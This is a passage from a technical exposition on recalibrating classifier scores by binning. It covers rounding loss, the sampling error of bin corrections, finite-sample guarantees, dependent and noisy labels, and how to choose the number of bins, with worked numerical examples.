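The quadratic rate only helps once the bins are narrow compared with the steepest part of the curve. A curve that climbs from 0.25 to 0.75 between scores of 0.45 and 0.55 has a slope of 5 there. The bound is 0.0625 with bins of width 0.1, the same as for a sudden jump of 0.5, and 0.0025 with bins of width 0.02. In practice L is unknown, and labelled data cannot rule out a steep stretch much narrower than the gaps between scores.

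### A guarantee without assumptions about the curve

Gopalan and colleagues assume nothing about the curve, and their guarantee is linear in the bin width. They use bins of width 2δ, so rounding moves a score by at most δ. They compare four predictors: the original, a rounded one that outputs each bin's midpoint, an ideal one that outputs each bin's true frequency, and an estimated one that outputs each bin's average label in a sample.

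1. Going from original to rounded changes the squared error by at most 2δ. The difference between two squared distances is the difference of the predictions, at most δ, times a factor of at most 2.
2. Going from rounded to ideal reduces the squared error by at least the square of the rounded predictor's absolute calibration error, as noted earlier (Lemma 7.3 in the paper).
3. Going from ideal to estimated raises the squared error by at most 2δ, as long as the two differ by at most δ on average.

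Adding these up gives their Corollary 7.5:

**reduction in squared error ≥ (calibration error of the rounded predictor)² − 4δ.**

The right-hand side is positive only if the calibration error exceeds 2√δ. For a calibration error of 0.1, δ must be below 0.0025, which takes more than 200 bins. With ten bins, δ is 0.05 and the bound allows the squared error to rise by up to 0.2. Unlimited data would remove the third step and halve the allowed increase to 0.1, still about twice the true worst case of 0.0475. With a constant residual of 0.05 in every bin, the procedure reduces the squared error by 0.0017, but the corollary does not guarantee any reduction.

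The looseness does little harm to the paper's purpose, which is to prove that a longer algorithm, calMA, stops. The algorithm is designed to produce a predictor that is calibrated and also *multiaccurate*, meaning that its residuals are nearly uncorrelated with every function of the input in a given collection. It alternates between the two goals because fixing one can spoil the other. If every step reduces the squared error by some minimum amount, the loop has to end.

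For a target error of α, Gopalan and colleagues set δ = α²/32 and recalibrate only when the rounded predictor's calibration error is at least α/2. Each recalibration then reduces the squared error by at least α²/4 − α²/8 = α²/8, so there can be at most 8/α² recalibrations. For α = 0.1, this gives 1,600 bins and at most 800 recalibrations.

The reCAL routine estimates the bin averages. It returns a predictor whose calibration error is at most δ and which differs from the ideal predictor by at most δ on average. It needs on the order of 1/δ⁴ labelled examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

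The exponent in the 1/δ⁴ sample size comes from the rarest bins that the proof has to handle. The proof leaves out bins that hold less than about δ² of the inputs, because there are at most about 1/δ of them and together they add only a fraction of δ to the error. Each remaining bin needs about 1/δ² examples for its average to be accurate to within a fraction of δ, and a bin with a δ² share of the inputs gets that many only if the whole sample has about 1/δ⁴. This is wasteful, because the proof requires the same accuracy for a bin that holds hardly any inputs as for one that holds most of them.

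Ignoring constants, 1/δ⁴ is 160,000 for ten bins and about 10¹⁴ for the 1,600 bins that calMA uses when α = 0.1. The analysis also requires a fresh sample at every pass.

Gopalan and colleagues needed far less data in their experiments, which used synthetic data with a few well-separated clusters for each label. They fitted on 3,000 points, calibrated on 1,000, and finished in three to five passes. But they recalibrated with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve, so their experiments don't test the grid.

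### Rounding at random

The linear worst case arises because equal scores always round to the same grid value. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) note in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that fixed rounding to m grid values can add calibration error of order 1/m. They instead round each score at random to one of the two neighbouring grid points, choosing the probabilities so that the rounded value equals the score on average. If the grid points are 0.4 and 0.5, a score of 0.43 becomes 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.5 with probability 0.3.

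Given the score, this rounding error averages zero and is independent of the label, so rounding raises the squared error by exactly the variance of the rounding error. For a score s between neighboring grid points a and b, that variance is (s − a)(b − s), which is at most w²/4 whatever the calibration curve. Then adding the mean residual at each grid point cannot increase the squared error.

Random rounding gives a modest gain despite the jump that makes ordinary binning harmful. With scores evenly spread between 0.4 and 0.5, the rounding adds 0.0017 to the squared error. The true frequency is 0.333 among the inputs rounded to 0.4 and 0.567 among those rounded to 0.5. After correction, the squared error is 0.0028 below that of the original scores, whereas ordinary binning leaves it 0.0108 above.

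However, two patients with the same score can receive different predictions, and so can the same patient on two occasions. This may be unacceptable where people have to explain or defend a decision.

Lu and colleagues also choose the grid points to suit the scores, which reduces the calibration error added by rounding to order 1/m². For a moderate number of functions, they achieve calibration and multiaccuracy to within ε using about ε^(−5/2) examples. They prove that deterministic predictors need more, about ε^(−8/3). Both numbers are far smaller than the analysis of calMA requires.

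A forecaster who must correct predictions one at a time, before seeing each label, can also avoid the linear increase in squared error. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* gives a method that draws each prediction at random from a grid. After about 1/ε³ rounds, its expected calibration error is at most ε, and its expected squared error is at most ε² above that of the original forecasts, even if an adversary picks the labels. Earlier methods needed about 1/ε⁸ and then 1/ε⁴ rounds for the same result. The paper also proves that any method needs at least order 1/ε³ rounds.

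### Why a monotone curve is not enough

Rounding can be harmful even when the calibration curve never falls, which is a natural assumption because a useful predictor should give higher scores to likelier events. The curve in the harmful example rises from 0.20 to 0.25, jumps to 0.65 and continues to 0.70.

A monotone curve can rise by at most 1 in total, which limits how many bins can contain a large rise. If the curve rises by d within a bin, the rounding loss there, measured against the curve, is at most d²/4. The values of d² over all bins sum to at most 1, so the predictor's total loss is at most a quarter of the largest share of inputs in any one bin. This bound is useful if every bin holds a small share.

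On a uniform grid, however, one bin can hold nearly all the inputs. Suppose an overconfident classifier gives 80 percent of its inputs scores spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. The event happens for 60 percent of those scored below 0.95 and for 90 percent of those above. Recalibrating with ten bins gives all of these inputs a prediction of 0.75, which lowers their mean squared error by 0.033. Predicting 0.6 for the lower half and 0.9 for the upper half would lower it by another 0.0225, or 0.018 averaged over all inputs.

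Twenty bins would put an edge at 0.95 and recover the loss. If the scores were packed between 0.99 and 1, with the jump at 0.995, 100 bins would put them all in one bin, and the grid would need 200 to separate them. For any fixed number of bins, some monotone curve and some clustering of scores produce the same problem. The damage relative to the original scores is still at most w/2, so narrow bins ensure that the procedure does little harm, but not that it captures most of the available gain.

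Equal-count bins limit the share of inputs in each bin. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) use this limit in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* to bound the loss for people who act on the predictions. Suppose someone acts whenever the probability exceeds a threshold v. If the true frequency never falls as the score rises, it crosses v at most once, so at most one bin can contain true frequencies on both sides of v. In every other bin, the bin's average leads to the same decision as the true frequencies. The remaining bin adds little loss if it holds few inputs, but on a uniform grid it may hold almost all of them. With equal-count bins, a score so common that it would overfill a bin gets its own bin, where rounding loses nothing because all the scores are equal. Sun and colleagues likewise need little more than a monotone curve to bound the sharpness that equal-count bins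 lose.

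## How accurate the estimated corrections are

The rounding losses so far are for unlimited calibration data, where every correction is exact. With n examples, each correction is an average over the examples in its bin, so it has sampling error. From here on, the grid is fixed and only the data vary.

Let q_b be the true frequency of label 1 in bin b. The corrected predictor outputs the average label ȳ_b there, so it is off by ȳ_b − q_b, which is also the error in the estimated correction. This calibration error comes only from sampling, however irregular the calibration curve is. Rounding reduces sharpness but adds no calibration error.

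### The variance of one correction

A label from bin b equals 1 with probability q_b, so its variance is q_b(1 − q_b). The average of n_b independent labels has variance

**Var(ȳ_b) = q_b(1 − q_b)/n_b ≤ 1/(4n_b).**

The correction differs from ȳ_b only by the grid value, so it has the same variance, and its standard error is the square root of that variance. Here are the standard errors for the five-bin example, using the observed frequencies in place of the true ones.

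| Scores | Examples | New prediction | Correction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 400 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 250 | 0.36 | +0.06 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 150 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.041 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 120 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.045 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 80 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.045 |

The lowest correction is more than three standard errors from zero, but the middle one is only about 1.5 standard errors away. If the true frequency in the third bin were exactly 0.5, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.06 or more about one time in six.

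### The average over all bins

To get the error for a random input, weight each bin by its share of the inputs, p_b. The bin receives about n·p_b examples, so its expected contribution to the squared calibration error is

p_b × q_b(1 − q_b)/(n·p_b) = q_b(1 − q_b)/n.

The share cancels. A rare bin has a noisier correction, but the noise affects proportionally fewer inputs. Summing over the bins gives

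**expected squared calibration error ≈ (1/n) Σ q_b(1 − q_b) ≤ B/(4n).**

The absolute calibration error is at most the square root of the squared calibration error, so its expected value is at most about ½√(B/n). With five bins and 1,000 examples, that bound is 0.035. A normal approximation based on the observed frequencies gives an expected absolute error of about 0.022. The grid values had a calibration error of 0.060 on the calibration set, so the corrections should remove well over half of it.

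Recalibration lowered the squared error on the calibration set by 0.00408, but this overstates the expected gain on new inputs because the corrections were fitted to the same labels. On average, sampling error in the corrections inflates the measured gain by (1/n) Σ q_b(1 − q_b) and reduces the gain on new data by the same amount. That quantity is 0.00093 here, so the expected gain on new inputs is about 0.0022, roughly half the measured gain.

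### Bins with few or no examples

The cancellation above treated n_b as exactly n·p_b, but n_b is random and can be zero. Statisticians call a predictor that returns the average outcome in each cell a *partitioning estimate*, and the classical analysis of these estimates in regression deals with both problems.

1. The count n_b has a binomial distribution, for which the expected value of 1/(n_b + 1) is at most 1/((n + 1)p_b).
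2. Whenever n_b is at least 1, 1/n_b is at most 2/(n_b + 1). The sampling variance of a bin therefore contributes at most p_b × ¼ × 2/((n + 1)p_b), which is less than 1/(2n).
3. The bin is empty with probability (1 − p_b)ⁿ. Any default prediction between 0 and 1 then has a squared error of at most 1, so empty outcomes add at most p_b(1 − p_b)ⁿ. This is never more than 1/(en), or about 0.37/n.

The total is below B/n for every distribution of scores and labels. The factor of 2 in step 2 is larger than necessary. For a bin with an expected count of 20, the average of 1/n_b is about 6 percent above 1/20, and this excess peaks at about 30 percent when the expected count is around four. So B/(4n) remains a good guide unless many bins are nearly empty.

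Even many empty bins may do little harm if they cover a small share of the inputs. Suppose 40 bins each cover 0.05 percent of the inputs. With 1,000 examples, about 24 of the 40 will be empty, and most of the others will contain a single label. But the 40 bins together cover only 2 percent of the inputs, so they can add at most 0.02 to the absolute calibration error.

### Uneven counts and the worst bin

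Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten bins, and a true frequency of 0.5 in every bin. The examples are either spread evenly across the bins or concentrated in one bin.

| Examples per bin | Root of expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected error in the worst bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in each | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.09 |
| 910 in one, 10 in each of the others | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.28 |

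When predictions crowd into some of the bins, the squared error stays the same and the absolute error falls. A bin that holds a share p_b of the n predictions contributes about p_b/√(n·p_b) = √(p_b/n) to the absolute error, and the sum of √p_b is largest when the shares are equal. The error in the worst bin, however, triples.

Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error*, point out that the largest gap may be in a bin that inputs reach too rarely for any practical sample to reveal it. They instead define each bin's error as its gap multiplied by its share of the inputs, and take the largest error. A bin with a share below ε then cannot have an error above ε, so only the larger bins matter, and there are at most 1/ε of them. Their algorithm needs about 1/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the minimum because distinguishing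 a frequency of ½ from ½ + ε takes that many. But with many bins, this measure can be small while the ordinary calibration error, which adds up the bins' errors, is large. If each of 20 bins has an error of 0.05, the measure is 0.05 and the ordinary calibration error is 1.

### A guarantee for every bin

A user who acts on one particular prediction needs to know how far off that prediction could be. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a large error without any assumption about the frequencies. If ȳ is the average of m independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that it differs from its expected value by t or more is at most 2exp(−2mt²).

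For a fixed grid, the labels in each bin are independent draws once we know the counts, so the inequality applies with m = n_b. To cover all B bins at once, allow each a failure probability of α/B. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of these, which is α. (This step, the union bound, doesn't require the bins to be independent.) Setting 2exp(−2n_b·t²) = α/B and solving for t gives the guarantee: with probability at least 1 − α, every bin satisfies

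**|ȳ_b − q_b| ≤ √(log(2B/α)/(2n_b)).**

For B = 10 and α = 0.1, log(200) is 5.30. The estimate for a bin with 100 examples is then within 0.163 of the bin's true frequency, and the estimate for a bin with 1,000 examples is within 0.0515. Using more bins widens the margin mainly because each bin has fewer examples. The logarithm has a small effect, since going from 10 bins to 100 raises the margin at 100 examples only to 0.195.

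Each bin needs about 1,060 examples for every estimated correction to be within 0.05 of its true value. If one bin covers 1 percent of the inputs, the whole calibration set needs about 106,000 examples. The sample size in the analysis of reCAL is large for the same reason.

In the five-bin example, the Hoeffding margins run from 0.076 in the lowest bin to 0.170 in the highest, and each is larger than the correction in its bin. Hoeffding's inequality therefore cannot show that any of the grid values was wrong. This is partly because it allows for a label variance of ¼ in every bin, whereas the variance in the lowest bin is about 0.056. Exact binomial intervals with the same allowance for five bins are narrower where the frequency is near 0 or 1. The interval for the lowest bin is roughly 0.035 to 0.095, which excludes the grid value of 0.1. The interval for the highest bin also excludes its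 grid value of 0.9, but the three middle corrections could still be due to chance.

### A typical input or every bin

Gupta and Ramdas distinguish two guarantees. *Conditional calibration*, the one just derived, means that with probability 1 − α over the calibration data, every prediction is within ε of its true frequency. *Marginal calibration* only requires that, with probability 1 − α over both the calibration data and a randomly drawn input, the prediction for that input is within ε of its true frequency.

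The difference can be large. We hold the counts of the five-bin example fixed, assume each bin's share of inputs equals its share of examples, and set ε = 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the failure probability of bin b by 2exp(−0.02n_b), which is 0.0007 for the lowest bin and 0.40 for the highest. Averaging the bounds over all five bins, weighted by the shares, gives 0.07 for a random input, and adding them gives 0.70 for any bin failing. So a random input has at least a 93 percent chance of a prediction within 0.1, but the chance that all five bins are within 0.1 is only guaranteed to be at least 30 percent.

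Marginal calibration also combines the randomness of the calibration set and of the input into one failure probability. A failure probability of 0.1 could mean that one calibration set in ten yields a predictor that is wrong everywhere, or that every calibration set yields a predictor that is wrong for a tenth of the inputs. Someone who has already fitted one predictor cannot tell from the guarantee which applies.

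Gupta and Ramdas connect these guarantees with the average error by plotting the probability that a random input's error is at most ε against ε. The area above this curve is the expected calibration error. One of their examples has ten bins with equal numbers of points, with errors from 0.0015 to 0.071 and an average of about 0.022. Nine of the ten bins have errors of at most 0.04, so the predictor meets a marginal guarantee with ε = 0.04 and α = 0.1. A guarantee for every bin would need ε = 0.071.

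The calibration error has a bound of order √(B/n) with high probability as well as in expectation. The error is a sum of absolute values, which equals the largest signed sum over all 2^B ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the bins. Hoeffding's inequality bounds each signed sum, and a union bound over all 2^B of them adds only B·log 2 to the exponent. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) contains a proof of this type.

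Empty bins need no special treatment in an argument of this kind, because the weighted error of a bin can be written as

p_b(ȳ_b − q_b) = [(labels equal to 1 in the bin)/n − p_b·q_b] − ȳ_b[n_b/n − p_b].

Each bracket is the difference between an average over all n examples and its expected value, so neither is divided by n_b. If the bin is empty, the identity holds with any default prediction in place of ȳ_b.

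A theorem in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* implies that, for any fixed set of B bins and n correctly labeled examples, the calibration error is at most 2√(2(B·log 2 + log(4/α))/n) with probability 1 − α. This bound establishes the rate but predicts the actual error poorly. With ten bins, 10,000 examples and α = 0.1, it is 0.092, while the expected error is at most about 0.016.

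### How many examples are enough

Calibration alone takes few examples. A constant predictor is a grid with one bin, so its expected error is at most ½/√n, and about 1/(4ε²) examples are enough to make that error at most ε. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* confirms that order ε⁻² examples are also necessary, because the task is the same as estimating an average.

A grid of spacing ε keeps most of the predictor's distinctions. It has B = 1/ε bins, and setting ½√(B/n) equal to ε gives a sample size of n = 1/(4ε³). The next table compares the sample sizes. Its last column assumes equal counts in all bins, the best case for a guarantee on every bin.

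| Target ε | Constant predictor, expected error ε | Grid of spacing ε, expected error ε | Grid of spacing ε, every bin within ε with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 250 | 2,650 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 2,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 250,000 | 3.8 million |

The exponent depends on how much the squared error may rise. Before any correction, the random rounding described earlier raises the squared error by at most w²/4 on a grid of spacing w, whatever the calibration curve. Keeping the sampling error at ε takes on the order of 1/(wε²) examples. If the squared error may rise by only about ε², w must be of order ε, and the sample size is of order ε⁻³. If a rise of about ε is acceptable, w can be of order √ε, and on the order of ε^(−5/2) examples are enough.

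Two results suggest that ε⁻³ is the right order when accuracy must hold to within ε², but neither proves it for held-out data. The lower bound in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* is for forecasts made one at a time. In its hard case, the forecasts cycle through a grid of spacing ε between ¼ and ¾, and each label is 1 with exactly the forecast probability. Until each value has occurred about 1/ε² times, the labels that followed it will typically average more than ε away from it. This mismatch on the realised sequence counts as calibration error in the online setting, but on held-out data the same forecaster has no calibration error and needs no correction, so this case does not show that correcting a fixed predictor is hard.

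In *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, Li and Yang (2026) study held-out error for a predictor whose calibration curve never falls and for which no single score has positive probability. In the worst case, any method that learns from n examples has squared error above that of the exact correction by at least order n^(−2/3), and fitting a non-decreasing curve attains this rate. Getting within ε² of the exact correction's squared error therefore takes order ε⁻³ examples. But this excess is the sum of squared calibration error and lost sharpness, and Li and Yang note that their lower bound does not carry over to calibration error alone. They also compare against the exact correction, while many users would only ask that recalibration not make the original predictor noticeably worse.

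No matching lower bound appears to be known for achieving both calibration error ε and at most ε² of extra squared error relative to the original predictor. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that order ε⁻³ samples are necessary for calibration on held-out data when the predictor must also be calibrated on a growing number of subgroups.

### Examples that depend on each other

All of these calculations assume that the n examples are independent. Suppose a bin holds 1,000 scans, 20 from each of 50 patients, and the labels of two scans from the same patient have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average label is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be if the labels were independent, so the 1,000 scans give about the same precision as 208 independent ones. A margin computed from Hoeffding's inequality with n = 1,000 would be too narrow by a factor of more than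 two.

Image segmentation is an extreme case of dependence between labels. A segmentation model gives every pixel a probability of belonging to some object, such as a tumour, and neighbouring pixels usually have the same label. Viti and Holler (2026), in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, replace Hoeffding's inequality with a bound that accounts for this dependence. They put the pixels in a fixed order and consider how much flipping one pixel's label would change the probability of label 1 at each later pixel. The total R is the sum of these influences plus 1 for the pixel itself, so it equals 1 when the labels are independent.

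Their bound also uses the label variance, so it is tighter in bins where the event is rare. When R is the same for every pixel, the variance is ¼ and ε is small, the bound reduces to Hoeffding's inequality with n_b/R² in place of n_b. If R is 10, then 100,000 pixels count as 1,000.

The exact influences are unknown, so Viti and Holler estimate them by fitting a small neural network that predicts each pixel's label from the earlier ones. The resulting guarantee is therefore an estimate too. It also assumes that, given a pixel's bin, the other pixels' bins carry no further information about its label, an assumption Viti and Holler concede may be too strong.

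On nine datasets, from skin lesions to street scenes, the observed errors were consistent with the estimated bound, while a bound that assumed independence would have been too tight. Binning was the only method tested that kept the error in every bin below 0.1 with a probability above 90 percent. The bin edges were chosen on separate data to give the bins equal counts. A uniform grid would have produced very uneven counts, because overconfident models give most pixels a probability near 0 or 1.

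### Wrong labels and changed populations

Errors in the labels bias the corrections, and more data does not remove the bias. Suppose an annotator marks 10 percent of true negatives and 90 percent of true positives as positive. In a bin with a true frequency of 0.06, the annotator's positive rate is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.148, and the corrected prediction converges to that value. A majority vote among three such annotators who err independently would lower the rate to 0.085, which is still too high.

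If the error rates are known, we can remove the bias. Let a be the annotator's positive rate on true negatives and b the positive rate on true positives. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* replaces each annotation A with (A − a)/(b − a), whose average in a bin is an unbiased estimate of the true frequency. This increases the variance per label, from 0.056 to 0.197 in the bin above, so the estimate needs about 3.5 times as many examples for the same accuracy.

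The paper's theorem for fixed bins covers this case. It multiplies the square-root term in the bound given earlier by 1 + 1/(b − a) instead of 2, and adds a term for errors in the estimated rates, which shrinks only as the estimates of a and b improve. Estimating a and b without true labels requires either three annotators, or two annotators and two groups of scores with different frequencies of label 1. The annotators must also err independently of each other, at rates that do not vary with the score.

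The paper tests the method on four tabular datasets with simulated annotators. The table shows the calibration error measured against the original labels of separate test examples.

| Dataset | Original predictor | Bins fitted to raw annotations | Bins fitted to adjusted annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.066 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| CreditDefault | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.015 |
| HMDA | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.008 |
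| MEPS | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.024 |

In a simulation that matched the method's assumptions about annotators, recalibrating on the raw annotations made three of the four predictors worse. A further test used photographs labelled by real people, whose mistakes depend on the image. Recalibrating on the raw annotations again increased the error against the reference labels, while the adjusted version reduced it.

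Every guarantee here concerns new inputs from the same population as the calibration set. If only the mix of scores changes, the corrections stay roughly right within narrow bins, but the average error rises if a rare, badly estimated bin becomes common. If the event becomes more common, the corrections go out of date in every bin, and this could not be detected from more examples of the old population. For example, if the odds of the event double overall while positive and negative cases look the same as before, the odds double in each bin too, and a bin with a true frequency of 0.60 moves to 0.75.

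## Choosing the bin width

Narrower bins reduce the rounding loss but increase the sampling error. Within a bin, the prediction ȳ_b differs from the true frequency μ(s) by the sum of the sampling error, ȳ_b − q_b, and the rounding error, q_b − μ(s). The rounding error averages to zero over the bin, so the cross term vanishes, and the mean squared distance from the prediction to the calibration curve is the sum of the two mean squared errors.

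If the slope of the calibration curve never exceeds L, the bounds from the two previous sections give

**expected squared distance to the curve ≤ about B/(4n) + L²/(4B²).**

This is also how far the squared error exceeds that of the best possible correction. Setting the derivative 1/(4n) − L²/(2B³) to zero gives the best number of bins,

**B = (2L²n)^(1/3),**

and the bound there is about 0.47(L/n)^(2/3). For 10,000 examples and a slope of at most 1, the best number is 27.

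| Bins | Bin width | Sampling error | Rounding loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.00025 | 0.00250 | 0.00275 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.00050 | 0.00063 | 0.00113 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.00068 | 0.00034 | 0.00102 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.00100 | 0.00016 | 0.00116 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00250 | 0.00003 | 0.00253 |

The minimum is flat, and with 20 or 40 bins the total is within 14 percent of its lowest value. Using t times the best number of bins multiplies the bound by (2t + 1/t²)/3, so doubling the number raises the bound by 42 percent and halving it raises the bound by 67 percent. L is unknown, but the best B grows only as L^(2/3), so a guess at L that is wrong by a factor of two raises the bound by at most 26 percent.

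With ten times as much data, the best number of bins only about doubles. It is 13 for 1,000 examples, with a bound of 0.0047, and 58 for 100,000 examples, with a bound of 0.00022. With 10,000 examples, the formula guarantees an improvement only if the original predictor's squared calibration error exceeds the bound of 0.00102, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.03 between score and true frequency.

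The formula is pessimistic because it assumes a label variance of ¼ in every bin and the worst arrangement of scores within each bin. For a calibrated predictor with evenly spread scores, the label variance averages 1/6 and the rounding loss is 1/(12B²). The best number of bins is then exactly n^(1/3), or about 22 for 10,000 examples, and the total loss is 0.00054.

Clustered scores need a finer grid, because only bins that receive inputs add sampling error. If all scores lie between 0 and 0.1, a tenth of the bins receive inputs and the sampling error is at most B/(40n). The best grid for 10,000 examples then has 58 bins, about six of which receive inputs.

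Without a bound on the slope, rounding can raise the squared error of the original predictor by up to w/2. The total increase is then at most B/(4n) + 1/(2B), which is smallest at B = √(2n). For 10,000 examples, this gives 141 bins and an increase of at most 0.007.

### The cube-root rule for equal-count bins

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) had already recommended B ≈ n^(1/3) in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, with a different justification. They obtain the same √(B/n) rate for the calibration error, and show that binning reduces the AUC (the chance that a random input with label 1 scores higher than a random input with label 0) by at most order 1/B. They take the cube root from the theory of histogram classifiers, which concerns yes-or-no decisions and bins of fixed size, and conjecture that the theory extends to equal-count bins.

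Sun and colleagues derive the rule from squared error, also for equal-count bins. They make three assumptions:

1. The scores have a continuous distribution, so that no single score has positive probability.
2. The calibration curve never falls.
3. Between any two scores, the curve rises by at most K times the share of inputs that score between them.

The third assumption replaces the slope bound L. If the density of the scores is at least d wherever scores occur, a slope of at most L implies K ≤ L/d. K can be very large if the curve rises steeply where scores are rare, which may happen when the predictor is badly miscalibrated.

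Their Theorem 1 says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the squared calibration error of the binned predictor is at most

(√(log(4B/δ)/(2(n/B − 1))) + 1/(n/B))²

when B divides n. This is of order B/n, up to a logarithm. The loss of sharpness is at most 2/B under the first two assumptions, and at most 8K²/B² if the third holds as well. Minimising the sum gives B of order n^(1/3) and a total error of order n^(−2/3), ignoring logarithms.

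The sharpness bound relies on each equal-count bin holding at most 2/B of all inputs, which is true with enough data. The third assumption then limits the curve's rise within a bin to 2K/B, so squared distances there are at most 4K²/B². The paper's proof instead sums the cubes of the bins' shares of the inputs, which gives the somewhat looser constant 8.

The theorem requires n to be at least c·B·log(2B/δ) for some constant c. Sun and colleagues note that their proof works with c = 2,420. For 27 bins and δ = 0.1, that means about 410,000 examples, so the theorem does not formally cover most calibration sets used in practice.

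Their simulations suggest that the rule holds much earlier. They drew inputs from two overlapping normal distributions, one for each label. The predictor they used is too cautious. For example, inputs with a score of 0.6 have label 1 about 84 percent of the time. They varied n from 100 to 10 million and B from 6 to 1,000, and computed the errors for the whole population.

| Part of the error | Predicted by the theorem | Fitted in the simulation |
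|---|---|---|
| Squared calibration error | B/n | B^0.98/n^0.99 |
| Lost sharpness | 1/B² | 1/B^1.83 |

The best number of bins grew as n^(1/3), and the error changed little around it.

There is less evidence about uniform grids. In another simulation with 5,000 examples, Sun and colleagues compared uniform and equal-count bins on two calibration curves, using 34 bins for one and 17 for the other. Over 100 calibration sets, the 90th percentile of the squared distance to the curve was 0.00086 for uniform bins and 0.00084 for equal-count bins on one curve, and 0.00081 and 0.00080 on the other. The scores were evenly spread, which made the two kinds of bins nearly the same, so clustered scores would be a harder test.

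The rule also applies when most of the labels come from an older population in which the event had a different frequency. Binning only the new labels would force a coarse grid, so Sun and colleagues fit the bins on the old data and then adjust each prediction z to w₁z/(w₁z + w₀(1 − z)). The weight w₁ is the ratio of the new frequency of label 1 to the old one, and w₀ is the same ratio for label 0. The new data are needed only to estimate one frequency, so their contribution to the error shrinks as 1/n instead of n^(−2/3). The method assumes that, within each label, cases look the same in both populations.

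In a test with 1,000 old examples and 100 new ones, the base rate fell from 0.5 to 0.1. The squared distance to the new calibration curve was 0.051 with bins fitted to the new data, 0.019 with bins fitted to the old data, and 0.0034 with the two-step method.

### When correcting a bin pays

The trade-off formula concerns the whole predictor. We can also ask whether a particular bin k, with n_k examples, mean residual r̄ and true frequency q, is worth correcting. With unlimited data, rounding and correcting changes the squared error by the rounding loss minus r̄², where the rounding loss is Var(s) + 2 Cov(s, r). Sampling adds the variance of the average label. The correction therefore pays, on average over calibration sets, only if

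**r̄² > rounding loss + q(1 − q)/n_k.**

Suppose the residual is 0.05 throughout a bin of width 0.1, the scores are evenly spread, and the label variance is 0.2. The squared mean residual r̄² is then 0.0025 and the rounding loss is 0.00083, so the sampling error can be at most 0.00167. The bin therefore needs at least 0.2/0.00167 = 120 examples. Shifting the scores by the mean residual causes no rounding loss here, so 0.2/0.0025 = 80 examples are enough.

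| Mean residual | Rounding, width 0.1 | Rounding, width 0.05 | Shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3,000 | 289 | 222 |
| 0.05 | 120 | 87 | 80 |
| 0.10 | 22 | 20 | 20 |

The numbers are examples per bin. Halving the width halves the number of examples in each bin, so a bin with 120 examples has enough to break even at a residual of 0.05, but each of its halves, with 60, does not.

In practice we know only the estimated correction c, and c² exceeds r̄² by the sampling variance on average. The variance therefore counts twice, and the test becomes c² > rounding loss + 2ȳ(1 − ȳ)/n_k. In the five-bin case with 1,000 examples, if the scores are evenly spread within each bin and the residual is constant there, the rounding loss is 0.2²/12 = 0.0033. Only the top two bins pass the test, with c² = 0.0100 against a threshold of 0.0073. Across all five bins, the expected gain of 0.0022 over the grid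 values is smaller than the rounding loss, so the procedure would probably make the original predictor slightly worse.

Ten bins would do better than five on the same data. The rounding loss would fall to 0.0008, and the sampling error would double to about 0.0019. Subtracting both from the average squared residual of about 0.0032 leaves a net gain of about 0.0005. Shifting with the original five bins would gain more, 0.0022.

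### The best number depends on the aim

Squared error is only one possible goal. If calibration is all that matters, the best number is one, which gives the constant predictor.

Requiring an error guarantee for each bin sets a maximum B but does not determine the best one. Gupta and Ramdas suggest using as many bins as the guarantee permits. With 10,000 examples spread evenly over the bins, Hoeffding's inequality allows at most 9 bins if all predictions must simultaneously be within 0.05 of their true frequencies with probability 0.9. A tolerance of 0.1 allows 31. If scores are clustered on a uniform grid, the bin with the fewest examples sets the limit, which may be much smaller. Sun and colleagues object that this approach does not measure how much sharpness is lost with the chosen number of bins.

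Different rules apply to bins used only to assess a predictor. For plotting calibration, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) treats the exact number of bins as unimportant, as long as they hold similar numbers of examples and none is empty. For testing whether a predictor is miscalibrated by more than ε, *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) derives a maximum number of bins proportional to n²ε⁴, which grows much faster than n^(1/3).

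### Choosing the number from the data

The calibration labels can also guide the choice. Comparing squared errors on the calibration set itself does not work, because splitting bins never increases that error.

Cross-validation avoids this by scoring each example with a correction fitted to other examples. For bin averages there is a shortcut. If we leave one example out, the average of the others in its bin misses its label by (y − ȳ_b) × n_b/(n_b − 1). The leave-one-out estimate of the squared error is therefore

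(1/n) Σ n_b ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b) × (n_b/(n_b − 1))²,

which needs only the two totals that the procedure already keeps for each bin. (A bin with a single example needs a default prediction, such as the grid value.) Compute it for several values of B, pick the smallest, and fit the corrections on all the data. In the five-bin example, the estimate is 0.1606, compared with 0.1628 for the uncorrected grid values. The difference of 0.0022 matches the expected gain on new inputs, whereas the squared error on the calibration set suggested 0.0041.

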